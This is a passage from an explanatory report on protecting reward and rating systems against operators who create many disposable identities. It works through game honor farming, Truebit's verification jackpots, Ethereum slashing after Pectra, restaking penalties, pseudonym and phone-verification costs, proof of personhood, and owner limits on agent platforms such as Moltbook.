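A fixed reward for punishing offenders makes this worse. An operator can create a character, have it commit the offence, and then kill it with the main identity to collect the reward, losing only a character that had nothing. If the reward is instead a fifth of what the killed character loses, killing a character that has nothing earns nothing. This prevents farming but does not deter the offender, who still has nothing to lose.

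EVE's militias had a related problem with new characters. A corporation needed an average standing of at least −2.0 to join a pirate militia, and some that fell short recruited fresh characters to raise their average. In September 2025, CCP raised the minimum to 0.0 to reduce killing among teammates, and said that fresh characters would no longer help. If a new character's standing is zero, that must be true, because adding zeros can't bring a negative average up to zero. A designer can check any entry requirement the same way, by asking whether a group could meet it by adding blank identities.

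### Paying less for each repeated kill

Some games limit farming by reducing the reward each time a player kills the same victim. World of Warcraft, a fantasy game by Blizzard, awards honor points for killing players of the opposing side. Two players can farm honor by meeting somewhere remote, where one repeatedly kills the other. In the forum thread *People can farm 200K honor an hour*, a player complained that pairs were doing this and that the game was not reducing their reward. Another player replied that the game might not display the reduction until later.

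The original rule cut the reward by 25 percentage points each time a player killed the same victim again, so the first four kills gave 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the full reward, and the fifth gave nothing. Engadget reported that Blizzard later reduced the cut to 10 points. This raised the most a killer could earn from one victim from 2.5 full rewards to 5.5.

Blizzard made the same change in World of Warcraft Classic, a re-release of the early game. In a statement quoted in the thread *Stop giving premades what they want*, Blizzard said the stricter rule had made sense when players could earn honor only in the open world. Most fighting had since moved to organised battlegrounds, where honest opponents meet repeatedly. A limit on repeated kills reduces their rewards as well as those of colluding pairs.

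In the main game, Blizzard dropped the reductions in 2008. According to *2.4 lifts diminishing returns on honor* (Rossi, 2008), the reductions had left losing teams with very little honor, and the calculation for hundreds of thousands of players was too heavy to run in real time. Under the new rule, every kill gave full honor until the victim had died 50 times. Engadget (2008) gives the reward as 20.9 honor at the highest level. The most honor one victim could yield rose from about 115 per killer to 1,045.

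Engadget's *Nethaera explains Honor calculations* (2007) describes the earlier rule as applying to each pair of killer and victim, so a second killer could start again at the full reward. An operator with several main identities could use each of them to farm the same victim. The limit of 50 deaths instead applied to the victim, regardless of who did the killing.

Neither type of limit stops an operator who can cheaply replace the victim. In the version of the example arena where new agents start with no points, each kill pays a bonus of ten cents and each victim costs five. The table shows what one victim would earn the operator under different limits:

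| Limit on repeated kills | Total bonus per victim | Profit per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kills at full reward | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| 10 points less each time | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| 25 points less each time | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Only the first kill pays | $0.10 | $0.05 |

Even under the strictest rule, the operator can discard each victim after one kill and make the same five cents from the next one. A limit on repeated kills works only if a new victim costs more than the operator can earn from it within the limit.

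World of Warcraft Classic comes closer to meeting this condition. According to Icy Veins' *WoW Classic Honor System Overview*, a victim must be within ten levels of the killer, so replacing a high-level killer's victim takes time spent leveling another character. The game also awards less for killing low-ranked victims, as many rating systems do.

However, the reductions in Classic reset after 24 hours, so a patient operator can reuse the same victims. If the arena used the same reset with steps of 10 points, an operator could buy a hundred victims once for $5 and earn $55 from them every day.

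## Requiring a stake and destroying part of it

Requiring a stake, or deposit, puts real money at risk for each disposable identity, but it does nothing to deter farming if the loser's whole stake goes to the winner.

If the example arena requires a $1 deposit and gives it to the killer, the operator deposits $1 for each victim, gets it back through the main identity, and still makes 25 cents. If the arena instead destroys 30 cents of the deposit and gives the killer the other 70, the operator loses 5 cents per victim.

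If the stake is *D* and the system destroys a share *b* of it, the burned loss is *bD*. Leaving aside other penalties, farming loses money when

bD > R − c

where *R* is the outside reward and *c* the cost of the identity, as before. The size of the stake alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. A $10 stake of which the arena destroys 1% deters less than a $1 stake of which it destroys 30%.

### How Truebit pays people to look for errors

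Truebit, a design for running large computations on behalf of Ethereum, has to reward people for exposing each other's mistakes without letting them stage the mistakes. Every computer that maintains Ethereum's ledger repeats every computation, so the network can only handle small ones. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, proposed giving each large computation to one party and paying others to check it:

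1. A *task giver* posts a computation, a payment for the answer, and a tax that goes into a prize fund.
2. A lottery picks one *solver* from those who have put down a deposit. The solver commits to two answers, one right and one wrong, by publishing a hash of each.
3. A random number decides which answer the solver must present. About once in a thousand tasks it is the wrong one, which is called a *forced error*.
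4. *Verifiers*, who have also put down deposits, repeat the computation and decide whether to challenge the answer.
5. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a *jackpot* from the prize fund. If the solver was not forced to give a wrong answer, the two sides play a "verification game" to settle who is right.

In the verification game, the solver publishes a record of the computation at several evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first point that looks wrong. They repeat this on the steps between that point and the previous one until only one step is in dispute, which Ethereum can check itself. With ten points per round, a computation of a million steps takes six rounds.

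Forced errors guarantee that verifiers who are paid for finding mistakes have some to find. Without forced errors, these verifiers would earn nothing if solvers never made mistakes, and they would stop looking. Paying verifiers simply for checking would let them claim to have checked without doing the work.

The random number combines a secret that the solver committed to earlier with the hash of the next Ethereum block. The task giver can't predict it when posting the task, and the solver can't predict it when committing to the two answers. Verifiers learn it only after they have decided whether to challenge.

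A jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing, so it must be worth roughly a thousand times the cost of checking one task. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that the tax would have to be 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation.

### Challenging one's own wrong answer

The jackpot is a kill reward because a verifier earns it by defeating a solver's answer. It is also mostly an outside reward, since it comes from taxes other people paid. An operator who runs both a solver and a verifier can try to collect it without computing anything.

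Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example in which the solver's deposit is 10 ETH and the expected jackpot is 1,000 ETH per task. Someone who submits a wrong answer and then challenges it would make 990 ETH on average. The 1,000 ETH is an average over all tasks, the great majority of which have no forced error. With one forced error per thousand tasks, the jackpot itself would have to be about a million ETH, so the figures are only an illustration.

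Their first remedy is to set each deposit above the expected jackpot plus the cost of a verification game. The deposit can be smaller than the jackpot itself. If the jackpot is 1,000 ETH and the expected payout is 1 ETH per task, a solver who always submits wrong answers loses about 999 deposits for each jackpot.

Under the second remedy, when a solver makes an error that was not forced, at most half of their deposit goes to the challengers. A solver who challenges their own answer therefore loses at least the other half. Likewise, a verifier who raises a false alarm loses their deposit, and only half of it goes to the solver.

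A designer should check how the two remedies interact. When Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that a group submitting wrong answers would lose money, they count the whole deposit as lost. But if the group also submits the challenges, it can get up to half back. With an expected jackpot of 1,000 ETH and a deposit of 1,100 ETH, the group might lose only 550 ETH per task. A losing solver also has to refund the task giver's taxes, which may make up the difference. A designer who doesn't want to rely on that refund can require a deposit of more than twice the expected jackpot, here more than 2,000 ETH, so that the unrecoverable half alone exceeds the jackpot.

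The unrecoverable half goes into the prize fund. Teutsch and Reitwießner call this burning, but an operator who wins a later jackpot gets some of it back. Destroying the money would prevent that.

An honest solver who draws a forced error is also allowed to challenge it. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect this, and the solver gets no ordinary fee for that task. The solver also has a reason to keep the forced error secret, since anyone who hears about it could claim a share of the jackpot. The design has to prevent one operator from claiming several shares.

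### Why the jackpot halves with each extra challenger

If a fixed jackpot were split equally among challengers, an operator could take most of it by challenging from many identities. Truebit therefore shrinks the total jackpot as the number of challengers grows, fast enough that each extra identity lowers the operator's total income.

Suppose *n* honest verifiers challenge an answer, along with a cartel that uses *k* identities. The cartel's share of the jackpot is k/(n+k). With one more identity its share would be (k+1)/(n+k+1). Writing J(m) for the total jackpot when there are *m* challengers, the extra identity reduces the cartel's income if

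k/(n+k) × J(n+k) > (k+1)/(n+k+1) × J(n+k+1)

which rearranges to

J(n+k+1) < J(n+k) × k/(k+1) × (n+k+1)/(n+k)

The last fraction is always above 1, and k/(k+1) is smallest, at one half, when the cartel has a single identity. Halving the jackpot for each extra challenger therefore always meets the condition. If a lone challenger would win *J*, then *k* challengers win J/2^(k−1) in total, where *k* now counts all challengers.

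No fixed reduction smaller than 50% would work in every case. If the total fell by 40%, a cartel facing nine honest challengers would raise its payout from 10% to about 10.9% of the original jackpot by adding a second identity.

The paper prints the wrong denominators in this step. It gives the cartel's shares as k/n and (k+1)/(n+1). With two cartel identities and one honest challenger, the cartel would get twice the jackpot. The error doesn't change the rule, because the printed fractions produce a factor of (n+1)/n, which is also above 1.

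The paper is also inconsistent about payouts, and this inconsistency does matter. Its derivation limits the total payout to J/2^(k−1), but its protocol description pays that amount to each challenger. Under the protocol description, an operator who is the only challenger would receive *J* with one identity and two payments of J/2 with two, so the second identity would cost only its fees. A third identity would reduce the operator's income to three quarters of *J*. An auditor needs to check which version the code uses.

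Here is how the total-payout version works with a jackpot of 1,000 ETH and four honest challengers:

| Cartel's identities | Cartel's income, fixed jackpot | Cartel's income, halving jackpot | Each honest challenger's income, halving jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ETH | 12.5 ETH | 12.5 ETH |
| 2 | 333 ETH | 10.4 ETH | 5.2 ETH |
| 3 | 429 ETH | 6.7 ETH | 2.2 ETH |

The rule removes the cartel's reason to add identities, but if the cartel adds them anyway, honest challengers lose even more than it does. Even without a cartel, four honest people who find the same error share a total of 125 ETH, while one person who found it alone would win 1,000 ETH.

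### How a hundred challenges can wipe out everyone's reward

Some attackers want a wrong answer accepted and don't care about the jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe one who joins as a verifier, checks tasks until a forced error appears, and then challenges it a hundred times. If one honest verifier also challenges it, the rule divides the jackpot by 2^100, which leaves almost nothing for anyone, including the attacker.

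Honest verifiers may then give up because they can't predict what they will earn. Once they have left, the attacker posts the task that was the real target, acts as its solver, and submits a wrong answer that nobody checks. The preparation is fairly cheap because the hundred challenges are correct, so the attacker forfeits no deposits. The attacker does need enough money to fund a hundred identities for a while and pay their fees.

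Under the proposed defense, verifiers choose tasks at random, and join or leave according to how many verifiers the taxes can support. In one calculation, the taxes support six verifiers per task and the attacker holds at most a sixth of the deposits, leaving an average of five honest verifiers per task. With *N* tasks, the chance that all 5*N* honest verifiers miss a particular one is (1 − 1/N)^(5N), which is always below 0.7%, so the attacker would almost certainly lose the solver's deposit. But this assumes that honest verifiers keep working after somebody has wiped out their jackpots.

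Two years later, Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi (2019), in *Bootstrapping a stable computation token*, described a version that begins with only a threat. The attacker announces that, in a certain type of task, they will challenge any forced error about a hundred times. If verifiers believe this, they have no reason to check those tasks. Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi credit variants of this attack to several people, including the developers of Arbitrum, another system for moving computation off Ethereum.

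### Paying randomly chosen participants instead

Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, objected that the shrinking jackpot makes it very hard for verifiers to know whether taking part will pay. Their alternative has no forced errors or jackpots. The system randomly chooses two or more solvers from everyone who has put down a deposit, and the chosen solvers split the task giver's fee equally if their answers agree. If they disagree, verification games decide who was wrong, and the losers forfeit their deposits.

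To discourage solvers from copying, each must submit a "proof of independent execution", a record of the computation mixed with a secret of their own. One solver could do the work for another only if both secrets were on the same computer or they sent each other the full record, which Koch and Reitwießner assume costs more than redoing the work. Sharing a secret is risky because anyone who learns it too early can claim half of that solver's deposit, but this doesn't deter an operator who owns both solvers. Koch and Reitwießner point out that such an operator saves work only when the system picks several of their identities for the same task, which is rare unless they control much of the pool.

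People outside the chosen group can still challenge an answer, and the reward for each still shrinks as their number grows. If *k* participants lose deposits of *D* and there are *n* successful outside challengers, each challenger gets kD/2^n. Together, the challengers receive half of the forfeited deposits when there are one or two of them, and less when there are more. The system destroys the rest, so an operator who punishes their own identity loses at least half of that identity's deposit.

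An attacker who controls a sixth of the solver accounts has at most a 2.8% chance of holding both places on a two-solver task, and less than a 0.5% chance of holding all three on a three-solver task. The task giver can pay for more solvers when the answer matters more. But Koch and Reitwießner concede that groups that agree to share answers could be more dangerous in their version, because usually nobody else has a reason to double-check.

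Teutsch and colleagues also proposed random selection, but in addition to the shrinking jackpot, so tasks would have to pass both kinds of check. The random selection protocol picks one more participant than the number of verifiers the task giver requested, makes one of them the solver, and splits the reward equally. Challenges from outsiders, however many, cannot reduce the pay of the people it picked.

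They also described a way to collect jackpots from *private tasks*, whose input data only the task giver has. Nobody else can check such a task, so an operator can act as task giver, solver and verifier without sharing the jackpot. The operator submits tasks that cost one unit, then two, then four, and so on. When a forced error occurs, the jackpot is proportional to the latest and largest task and more than covers everything spent so far.

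The attacker's money limits this strategy. With one forced error per thousand tasks, twenty rounds of doubling would cost more than a million units and have only about a 2% chance of reaching a jackpot. Teutsch and colleagues therefore recommend either keeping forced errors rare enough that doubling becomes too expensive or forcing an error in every task so there is no gamble to exploit.

### Ethereum's penalty for a self-reported offence

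Ethereum rewards participants for reporting each other. Its *validators* are identities that propose and vote on new blocks, and each must stake at least 32 ETH. A validator that signs contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same position in the chain, loses part of its stake. The validator that proposes the block containing the evidence receives the reward. An operator with several validators could have one commit the offence and hold back the evidence until another is due to propose a block.

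Before the Pectra upgrade in May 2025, operators lost money by reporting themselves. According to Eth2 Book's *Slashing*, the offender immediately lost 1/32 of its balance and the reporter received 1/512 of that balance. For a 32 ETH validator, the penalty was 1 ETH and the reward was 0.0625 ETH, so an operator who reported themselves lost 0.9375 ETH, which the system destroyed.

Pectra let validators earn rewards on balances of up to 2,048 ETH, rather than 32 ETH, so that large operators could combine their validators. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) had warned that the initial penalty on a validator of that size would be 64 ETH, which would discourage operators from combining validators. They suggested a fixed penalty or one that grew more slowly than the balance. The developers instead kept the penalty proportional to the balance but made it much smaller.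 In Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which covers Pectra's changes to validators, the initial penalty and the reporting reward are both 1/4096 of the balance.

For a 32 ETH validator, each is now about 0.0078 ETH. An operator who collects the reward for reporting their own validator gets the whole initial penalty back. Two other penalties still apply:

- The system treats the offender as absent for about 36 days and charges it for every vote it misses. mike and barnabé calculated a total of about 0.068 ETH for a 32 ETH validator when 24 million ETH was staked across the network.
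- A *correlation penalty* grows with the amount of stake that other offenders lose at around the same time. If offenders hold a third of all stake, they lose everything.

The table compares the cost of a single self-reported offence before and after Pectra, assuming 24 million ETH staked in both cases:

| 32 ETH validator | Before Pectra | After Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | 1 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
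| Reporting reward | 0.0625 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Charge for missed votes | 0.068 ETH | 0.068 ETH |
| Correlation penalty | 0 | 0.0001 ETH |
| Operator's net loss | about 1.005 ETH | about 0.068 ETH |

Self-reporting still loses money, but about a fifteenth as much as before, and nearly all of the loss comes from the charge for missed votes. That charge falls as total stake rises, but with 36 million ETH staked it would still be about 0.055 ETH, seven times the reporting reward. mike and barnabé had mentioned shortening the 36-day period as a possible way to make slashing less harsh, but doing so now would cut the main cost of self-reporting.

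Pectra made the correlation penalty more useful against an operator with many validators. The old calculation rounded down to a whole number of ETH, so 1,000 small validators committing an offence together would have paid nothing extra. Under the new calculation, each would lose another 0.128 ETH. In the example arena, by contrast, the cost per victim does not rise with the number of victims.

Ethereum's *Fulu* specification, in force since the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, leaves these slashing rules unchanged. The next major upgrade had no date for the main network as of late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). An auditor should take the figures from the specification, because explanatory pages can be out of date. Eth2 Book's page, for example, still had the old penalty and reward in January 2026.

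It's unclear why anyone would report themselves under the current rules. Benjamin Edgington, who wrote the Eth2 Book, could not see an advantage even before Pectra. One suggested motive was to escape the growing penalties on absent validators when the network is in trouble, but he noted that a validator can leave voluntarily instead. If a designer copied these rules without Ethereum's other penalties, a reporting reward equal to the initial penalty would leave no deterrent.

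### Splitting a stake to protect part of it

A penalty can only take what an identity has staked, so an operator can limit the loss by moving money elsewhere before breaking the rules. This is a particular problem in *restaking*, where participants use one deposit to secure several services. Suppose an attack on a service needs 100 ETH. An attacker with 200 ETH in one identity may lose all of it, but if they split the money between two identities and attack with one, they keep at least 100 ETH.

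In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2026), Chitra, Penna and Schneider call this a Type I attack. In a Type II attack, several of the operator's identities take part, and the split itself lowers the total penalty. They study two rules that take only part of an attacker's stake.

The first, *marginal slashing*, lets each attacker keep the amount by which their group's stake exceeded what the attack needed. An attacker gains nothing by holding money back, because they would have kept the surplus anyway. But the rule deducts the same surplus from each identity's loss, so an attacker can lose less by splitting their stake. In one example, an attacker with a stake of 1.5 units loses 1.33 as a single identity, but only about 1 after splitting into three identities that all attack.

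*Multiplicative slashing* takes the same fraction from every identity attacking the same services, so splitting a stake among several attackers doesn't change the total loss. However, an attacker can sometimes lose less by keeping part of their stake out of the attack. In the same example, attacking with 1.4 units instead of 1.5 lowers their loss from about 1.40 to 1.36 and raises the other attackers' losses. This may not be worthwhile if the attackers divide the proceeds by stake, since it also reduces the attacker's share. For attacks on a single service, Chitra and colleagues proved that it is never worthwhile when the attack is profitable.

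They then proved that no rule of a certain kind can remove the incentive for both types of attack in every situation. The result covers rules that meet three conditions:

- Splitting a stake among identities that behave identically does not change the total penalty.
- The penalties reduce the attackers' remaining stake to no more than the attack required.
- No identity loses more than its stake or receives money from the penalty.

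The proof starts from the first condition, which a rule needs to stop Type II attacks. It then considers an attacker who targets two services with different penalty rates. If the higher rate is large enough, the attacker saves more in penalties by holding back a little stake than they lose in proceeds, so a Type I attack pays.

According to the paper's abstract, no slashing mechanism can prevent both types, but the proof depends on these conditions. The proof also doesn't show that splitting is profitable in every network. In the paper's model of a network where all services are alike, splitting a stake makes an attack less likely to succeed. Splitting can make success more likely when there are two kinds of services that require different amounts of stake to attack.

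Chitra and colleagues suggest that services approve new participants, which limits how many identities an attacker can use, but they say the impossibility result still holds. The first example is the most relevant to a designer worried about farming. An operator will put no more than the required minimum into each disposable identity, so that minimum must be large enough to cover the intended penalty. Money in the main identity doesn't count toward the penalty unless the system can prove that the two identities are connected.

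### What stakes cost honest newcomers

A stake keeps out anyone who can't afford it, whatever their intentions. A newcomer who wants to run an Ethereum validator needs 32 ETH before earning anything. In Truebit, a verifier needs a deposit larger than the expected jackpot and then has to wait for an error to appear. Someone who checked 1,000 tasks would have about a 37% chance of never finding a forced error. Koch and Reitwießner expected this uncertainty to push people into pools that share jackpots, and those pools could become the cartels that the design is meant to resist.

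Newcomers also make mistakes. Eth2 Book attributes all but one of the Ethereum slashings before it was written to operators running the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. Edgington argued that the old 1 ETH penalty mainly punished small participants for this error and should be removed. Pectra's reduction of the penalty helps them, but it also removed most of the cost of self-reporting.

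Both Ethereum and Truebit take stakes for offences or errors that a careful participant can usually avoid. A game or marketplace that burns part of a stake after every defeat also penalizes careful participants, because somebody has to lose each match. In the version of the arena where new agents start with no points, each kill pays a bonus worth ten cents. If an operator can reuse the same victim many times, the cost of creating it becomes negligible per kill, and the arena must burn at least ten cents per defeat to stop farming. Each honest match then pays the winner ten cents and costs the loser at least as much. Honest players as a group gain nothing from the bonus, and money in effect moves from beginners, who lose most often, to the winners.

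A designer can at least avoid asking newcomers for more money than it takes to deter farming. If the arena promptly refunds the part of the stake it doesn't destroy, an operator can reuse that money for the next victim, so a large refundable deposit adds little to the cost of farming. Destroying all of a 30-cent stake deters an operator as much as destroying 3% of a $10 stake, and it lets newcomers enter with 30 cents instead of $10.

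## Making identities cost money, proof or time

An operator gets back any part of a deposit that the system doesn't destroy. A designer can instead raise *c*, the cost of having an identity, by charging a fee, asking for proof of who owns the account, or making the account wait before its results count. In the example arena, where each victim earns $0.30 and costs $0.05 to create, a registration fee of more than $0.25 would make farming unprofitable. If the arena let the same victim die ten times, those deaths would bring in about $2.30 rather than $3.00, because each kill takes a tenth of the victim's remaining points. The fee would then have to exceed $2.25.

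The right value for *c* is the price of the cheapest way to meet the requirement. An operator who buys in bulk may spend far less on each identity than an honest newcomer who uses their own phone number and waits out a probation period.

### One-off and recurring fees

A fee on each identity costs an operator more than an honest user because the operator needs many identities. In the earlier ERC-8004 example, raising an agent's average rating from 40 to 90 took 25 ratings and cost about seven cents. If each rater had to pay $1 to register, the same ratings would cost $25, while a real customer would pay $1. But identities can be reused, so an operator who sold ratings could use the same 25 identities for a hundred agents, at 25 cents per agent.

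A recurring fee charges for that kind of reuse, but it is weaker against identities with short lives. The table compares a registration fee of $1 with a fee of ten cents a month:

| Identity | Total under the one-off fee | Total under the monthly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Victim discarded on its first day | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Rater kept for two years | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| Honest player who stays for five years | $1.00 | $6.00 |

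A one-off fee suits an arena where a new identity can serve as a victim immediately. A monthly fee suits a system where an identity has to exist for a long time before it can earn anything, although the honest users who stay longest pay the most.

### Why newcomers pay even when joining is free

Friedman and Resnick (2001) argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that newcomers have to accept some disadvantage wherever names are easy to replace. Established members treat all newcomers worse because any of them might be someone who misbehaved, dropped their old name and came back. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

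In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If each tries to exploit the other, neither gets anything. In each period a fixed share of players, α, leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what an identity has done, but any player can switch to a new identity for free and pass for a newcomer.

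If players could not change identities, they could deter cheating by exploiting anyone who had misbehaved in the previous period. When changing identities is free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning under another name. Players could still remove the reason to cheat by agreeing that everyone stops cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for good.

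Cooperation can survive such mistakes if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes exploit them. Anyone who drops a bad name then has to pay again. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where mistakes are rare, no equilibrium does noticeably better than this one, in which the average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each period, the average player stays for ten periods. By their formulas, established players then exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and each player loses about half a point out of a possible ten.

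Dues also discourage disposable identities, but only if someone other than the operator collects them. An operator who can steer new identities toward their own main identity gets the dues back, so a rule that lets veterans take points from newcomers can itself become a kill reward. Friedman and Resnick considered sharing entry fees among existing members because this wastes nothing, but an operator who holds a third of the existing identities would recover a third of every fee. They also suggested that the platform could keep the fees or give them to charity, which would prevent the operator from recovering them.

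An entry fee lets members trust newcomers from the start, but one price may not suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. If players stay for ten periods on average, taking part is worth at most 10 points. A wealthy player gains a point by cheating once, and the fee for a new identity matters only a hundredth as much to them as to a poor player, so it has to exceed 100 to deter them. Poor players would stay away rather than pay that much for something worth 10.

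It is easier to set an identity fee that deters farming for money, because a rich operator has no more reason than a poor one to spend 35 cents to get 30. It is harder when the reward is rank or access, which a wealthy operator may value at far more than most honest beginners could pay to join.

### The market price of a verified account

Many platforms are free to join but text a code to the new user's phone. This limits fake accounts only if phone numbers are hard to get, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the codes openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of these vendors' prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study in *Science* behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

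Suppose the arena required such a code from every new agent, and the code cost the average for its country in the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Profit per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | −$4.68 |
| Australia | $3.24 | −$2.99 |
| United States | $0.26 | −$0.01 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.17 |

If an arena accepts phone numbers from any country, someone creating fake accounts has to pay only the price of the cheapest country's numbers. By September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications because of a new law in Russia, but a buyer could switch to British numbers for two cents more.

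Prices also depend on the platform. The global average price was $0.08 for Meta and Shopify, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A small platform can't count on the cost of a SIM card to protect it, because one card works for hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from the most popular apps and then sell cheap verifications for the rest.

The listed price of a verification code doesn't account for failed attempts. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor, but more than 90% worked with another. If buyers also paid for failed attempts, a 26-cent code would cost about $1.24 per working account from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM looks like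 an ordinary customer's.

The security company Trend Micro reported in 2022 that groups with bulk accounts had quickly turned sign-up and in-game bonuses into money. It advised companies to require other checks besides text-message verification before offering any bonus with a cash value.

### Proving that each account has its own person

*Proof of personhood* means evidence that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account in the same system. Friedman and Resnick described a way to provide it without revealing who the person is, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier:

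1. A player writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The player signs the outside with their real name.
2. A trusted intermediary checks that this person has not asked for a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
3. The player takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that the pseudonym is their only one.

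Software can do the same with a *blind signature*, a cryptographic method of signing a message without seeing it. The intermediary learns that the player has a pseudonym but not which one, unless it can guess from the timing. The player can get a separate pseudonym for each game or marketplace, so nobody can connect their conduct in one with that in another.

Limiting each person to one credential doesn't stop them from lending it. The blockchain Idena aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin (Idena's founder) and Berman, documents how a market for borrowed credentials grew up around it.

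To keep an Idena account, a person had to pass a test every one to three weeks. Everyone took it at the same time and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. One person could rarely pass the test for two accounts, and very rarely for three. The puzzles kept software out from August 2019 to May 2022, but Ohlhaver and colleagues warned that newer AI models might solve them. A designer should test any such puzzle against current models before relying on it.

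The rewards were worth $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work per round. That was enough for operators, whom the paper calls "puppeteers", to recruit people to take the tests and hand over the keys to their accounts. Some operators paid these people, and others may not have. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

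Idena correctly verified that nearly every account had a human behind it. One operator could still control hundreds of accounts, because the test didn't show who held an account's keys after a person had solved the puzzles.

For an auditor, *c* is therefore the lowest rent that anyone would accept for a credential, and when the test is online, that person can live anywhere. If the arena required a credential that rented for $2 a round, an operator would lose money on a victim that died once for 30 cents. But if the arena paid a ten-cent bonus each time the same victim died, the operator would recover the rent after 20 deaths. Personhood checks therefore also need a limit on how much each identity can earn.

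### Counting the agents behind each owner

People have good reasons to run several agents, so a platform for agents can't simply limit each person to one. It can instead tie each agent to a named owner. This records who is responsible for the agent, but it does nothing against farming if the platform still counts every agent as a separate party, because one verified owner with a hundred agents can then supply a hundred defeats or ratings.

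Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) gives an average of 88 agents per owner on Moltbook, but this may include the 500,000 accounts that Gal Nagli said he had registered. Without them, the average would be about 59. Neowin put the number of those accounts at more than 400,000, and excluding that many would give an average of up to 65.

Even the lower figure may overstate how many agents a typical owner had claimed, because agents could register without an owner. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), registering took a single request with no login, and a person confirmed ownership afterward. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reported that Moltbook listed 2.92 million agents on 1 October 2026, and 214,000 of them (7.3%) had a verified human owner. If the same share had applied in February, the average owner would have had about six verified agents.

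To claim an agent, the owner confirms an email address and posts a code on X. An operator who wants to pose as another owner therefore needs another X account, and phone verification for one costs ten cents on average, according to the Cambridge index. Moltbook also uses a reverse captcha, a test meant to show that the participant is a machine. This adds almost nothing to *c*, because the operator's agents are machines and can pass it.

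There was little need to buy owner accounts in Moltbook's first weeks, because one human account could control hundreds of agents. Li (2026) reported this in *The Moltbook Illusion* and found that the platform had no way to detect or prevent coordination among them. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. Requiring money, proof or time for each identity would not have stopped them, because they needed only four.

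A platform can make owner records useful by applying its limits to owners. It can refuse to pay for events between agents with the same owner, cap what one owner's agents earn together, and combine their ratings of another agent into one. An operator who wants 25 ratings to count separately then needs 25 owners. These would cost $2.50 as X accounts at ten cents each, or $50 as personhood credentials rented at $2 each.

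Marketplaces that want to share such limits would need to recognise the same owner across platforms. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure needed to control multi-agent systems.

A system can also require owners to prove control again from time to time, as Idena did. Moltbook unintentionally tested this after its security breach, when it reset every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that about three quarters of the agents that had posted at regular, apparently automatic intervals then disappeared from the data. Some of their owners had probably lost interest anyway, so the figure does not measure how well repeated checks deter farming.

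### Why waiting only delays a farm

Age rules depend on operators wanting their money quickly. Suppose the arena ignores defeats of agents less than 90 days old. An operator who registers about 11 agents a day earns nothing for three months, but by then has about 1,000 agents. As long as the operator keeps registering 11 a day, another 11 will reach the age limit every day indefinitely.

The number of accounts an operator can use each day is the number held divided by the required age in days. Raising the requirement to 180 days halves the supply, but the operator can restore it by holding another 1,000 agents, which cost $50. At a profit of 25 cents each, 11 victims bring in about $2.80 a day, so the extra agents pay for themselves in 18 days once they are old enough. An honest newcomer with one account has to wait the full 180 days.

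A minimum age deters farming better when keeping an identity costs money. With a fee of ten cents a month and no age rule, each victim costs the operator 15 cents in total and leaves a profit of 15 cents. If the victim must also be 90 days old, the operator pays three monthly fees, which raises the total cost to 35 cents and turns the profit into a loss of five cents.

The delay also gives the platform more time to find farmed accounts before it pays for them. If it removes 1% of them each day, about 40% will last 90 days, and each survivor will have cost the operator about 12 cents instead of five. Farming in the arena would still be profitable at that cost.

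A platform might ask agents to stay active while they wait. Moltbook instructs agents to check the site every 30 minutes, which comes to 4,320 visits in 90 days. If each visit used a language model and cost a hundredth of a cent, aging an agent this way would cost 43 cents, more than the arena's reward. But a plain script could make the same visits for much less, so counting visits would not be enough.

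Probation similarly lets new accounts take part with restrictions. *Form Without Function* describes a rules file that Moltbook added early on, with rate limits and restrictions on what new agents could do in its communities. Agents run on their owners' machines, where an operator can delete any instruction, so the platform has to enforce probation on its own servers.

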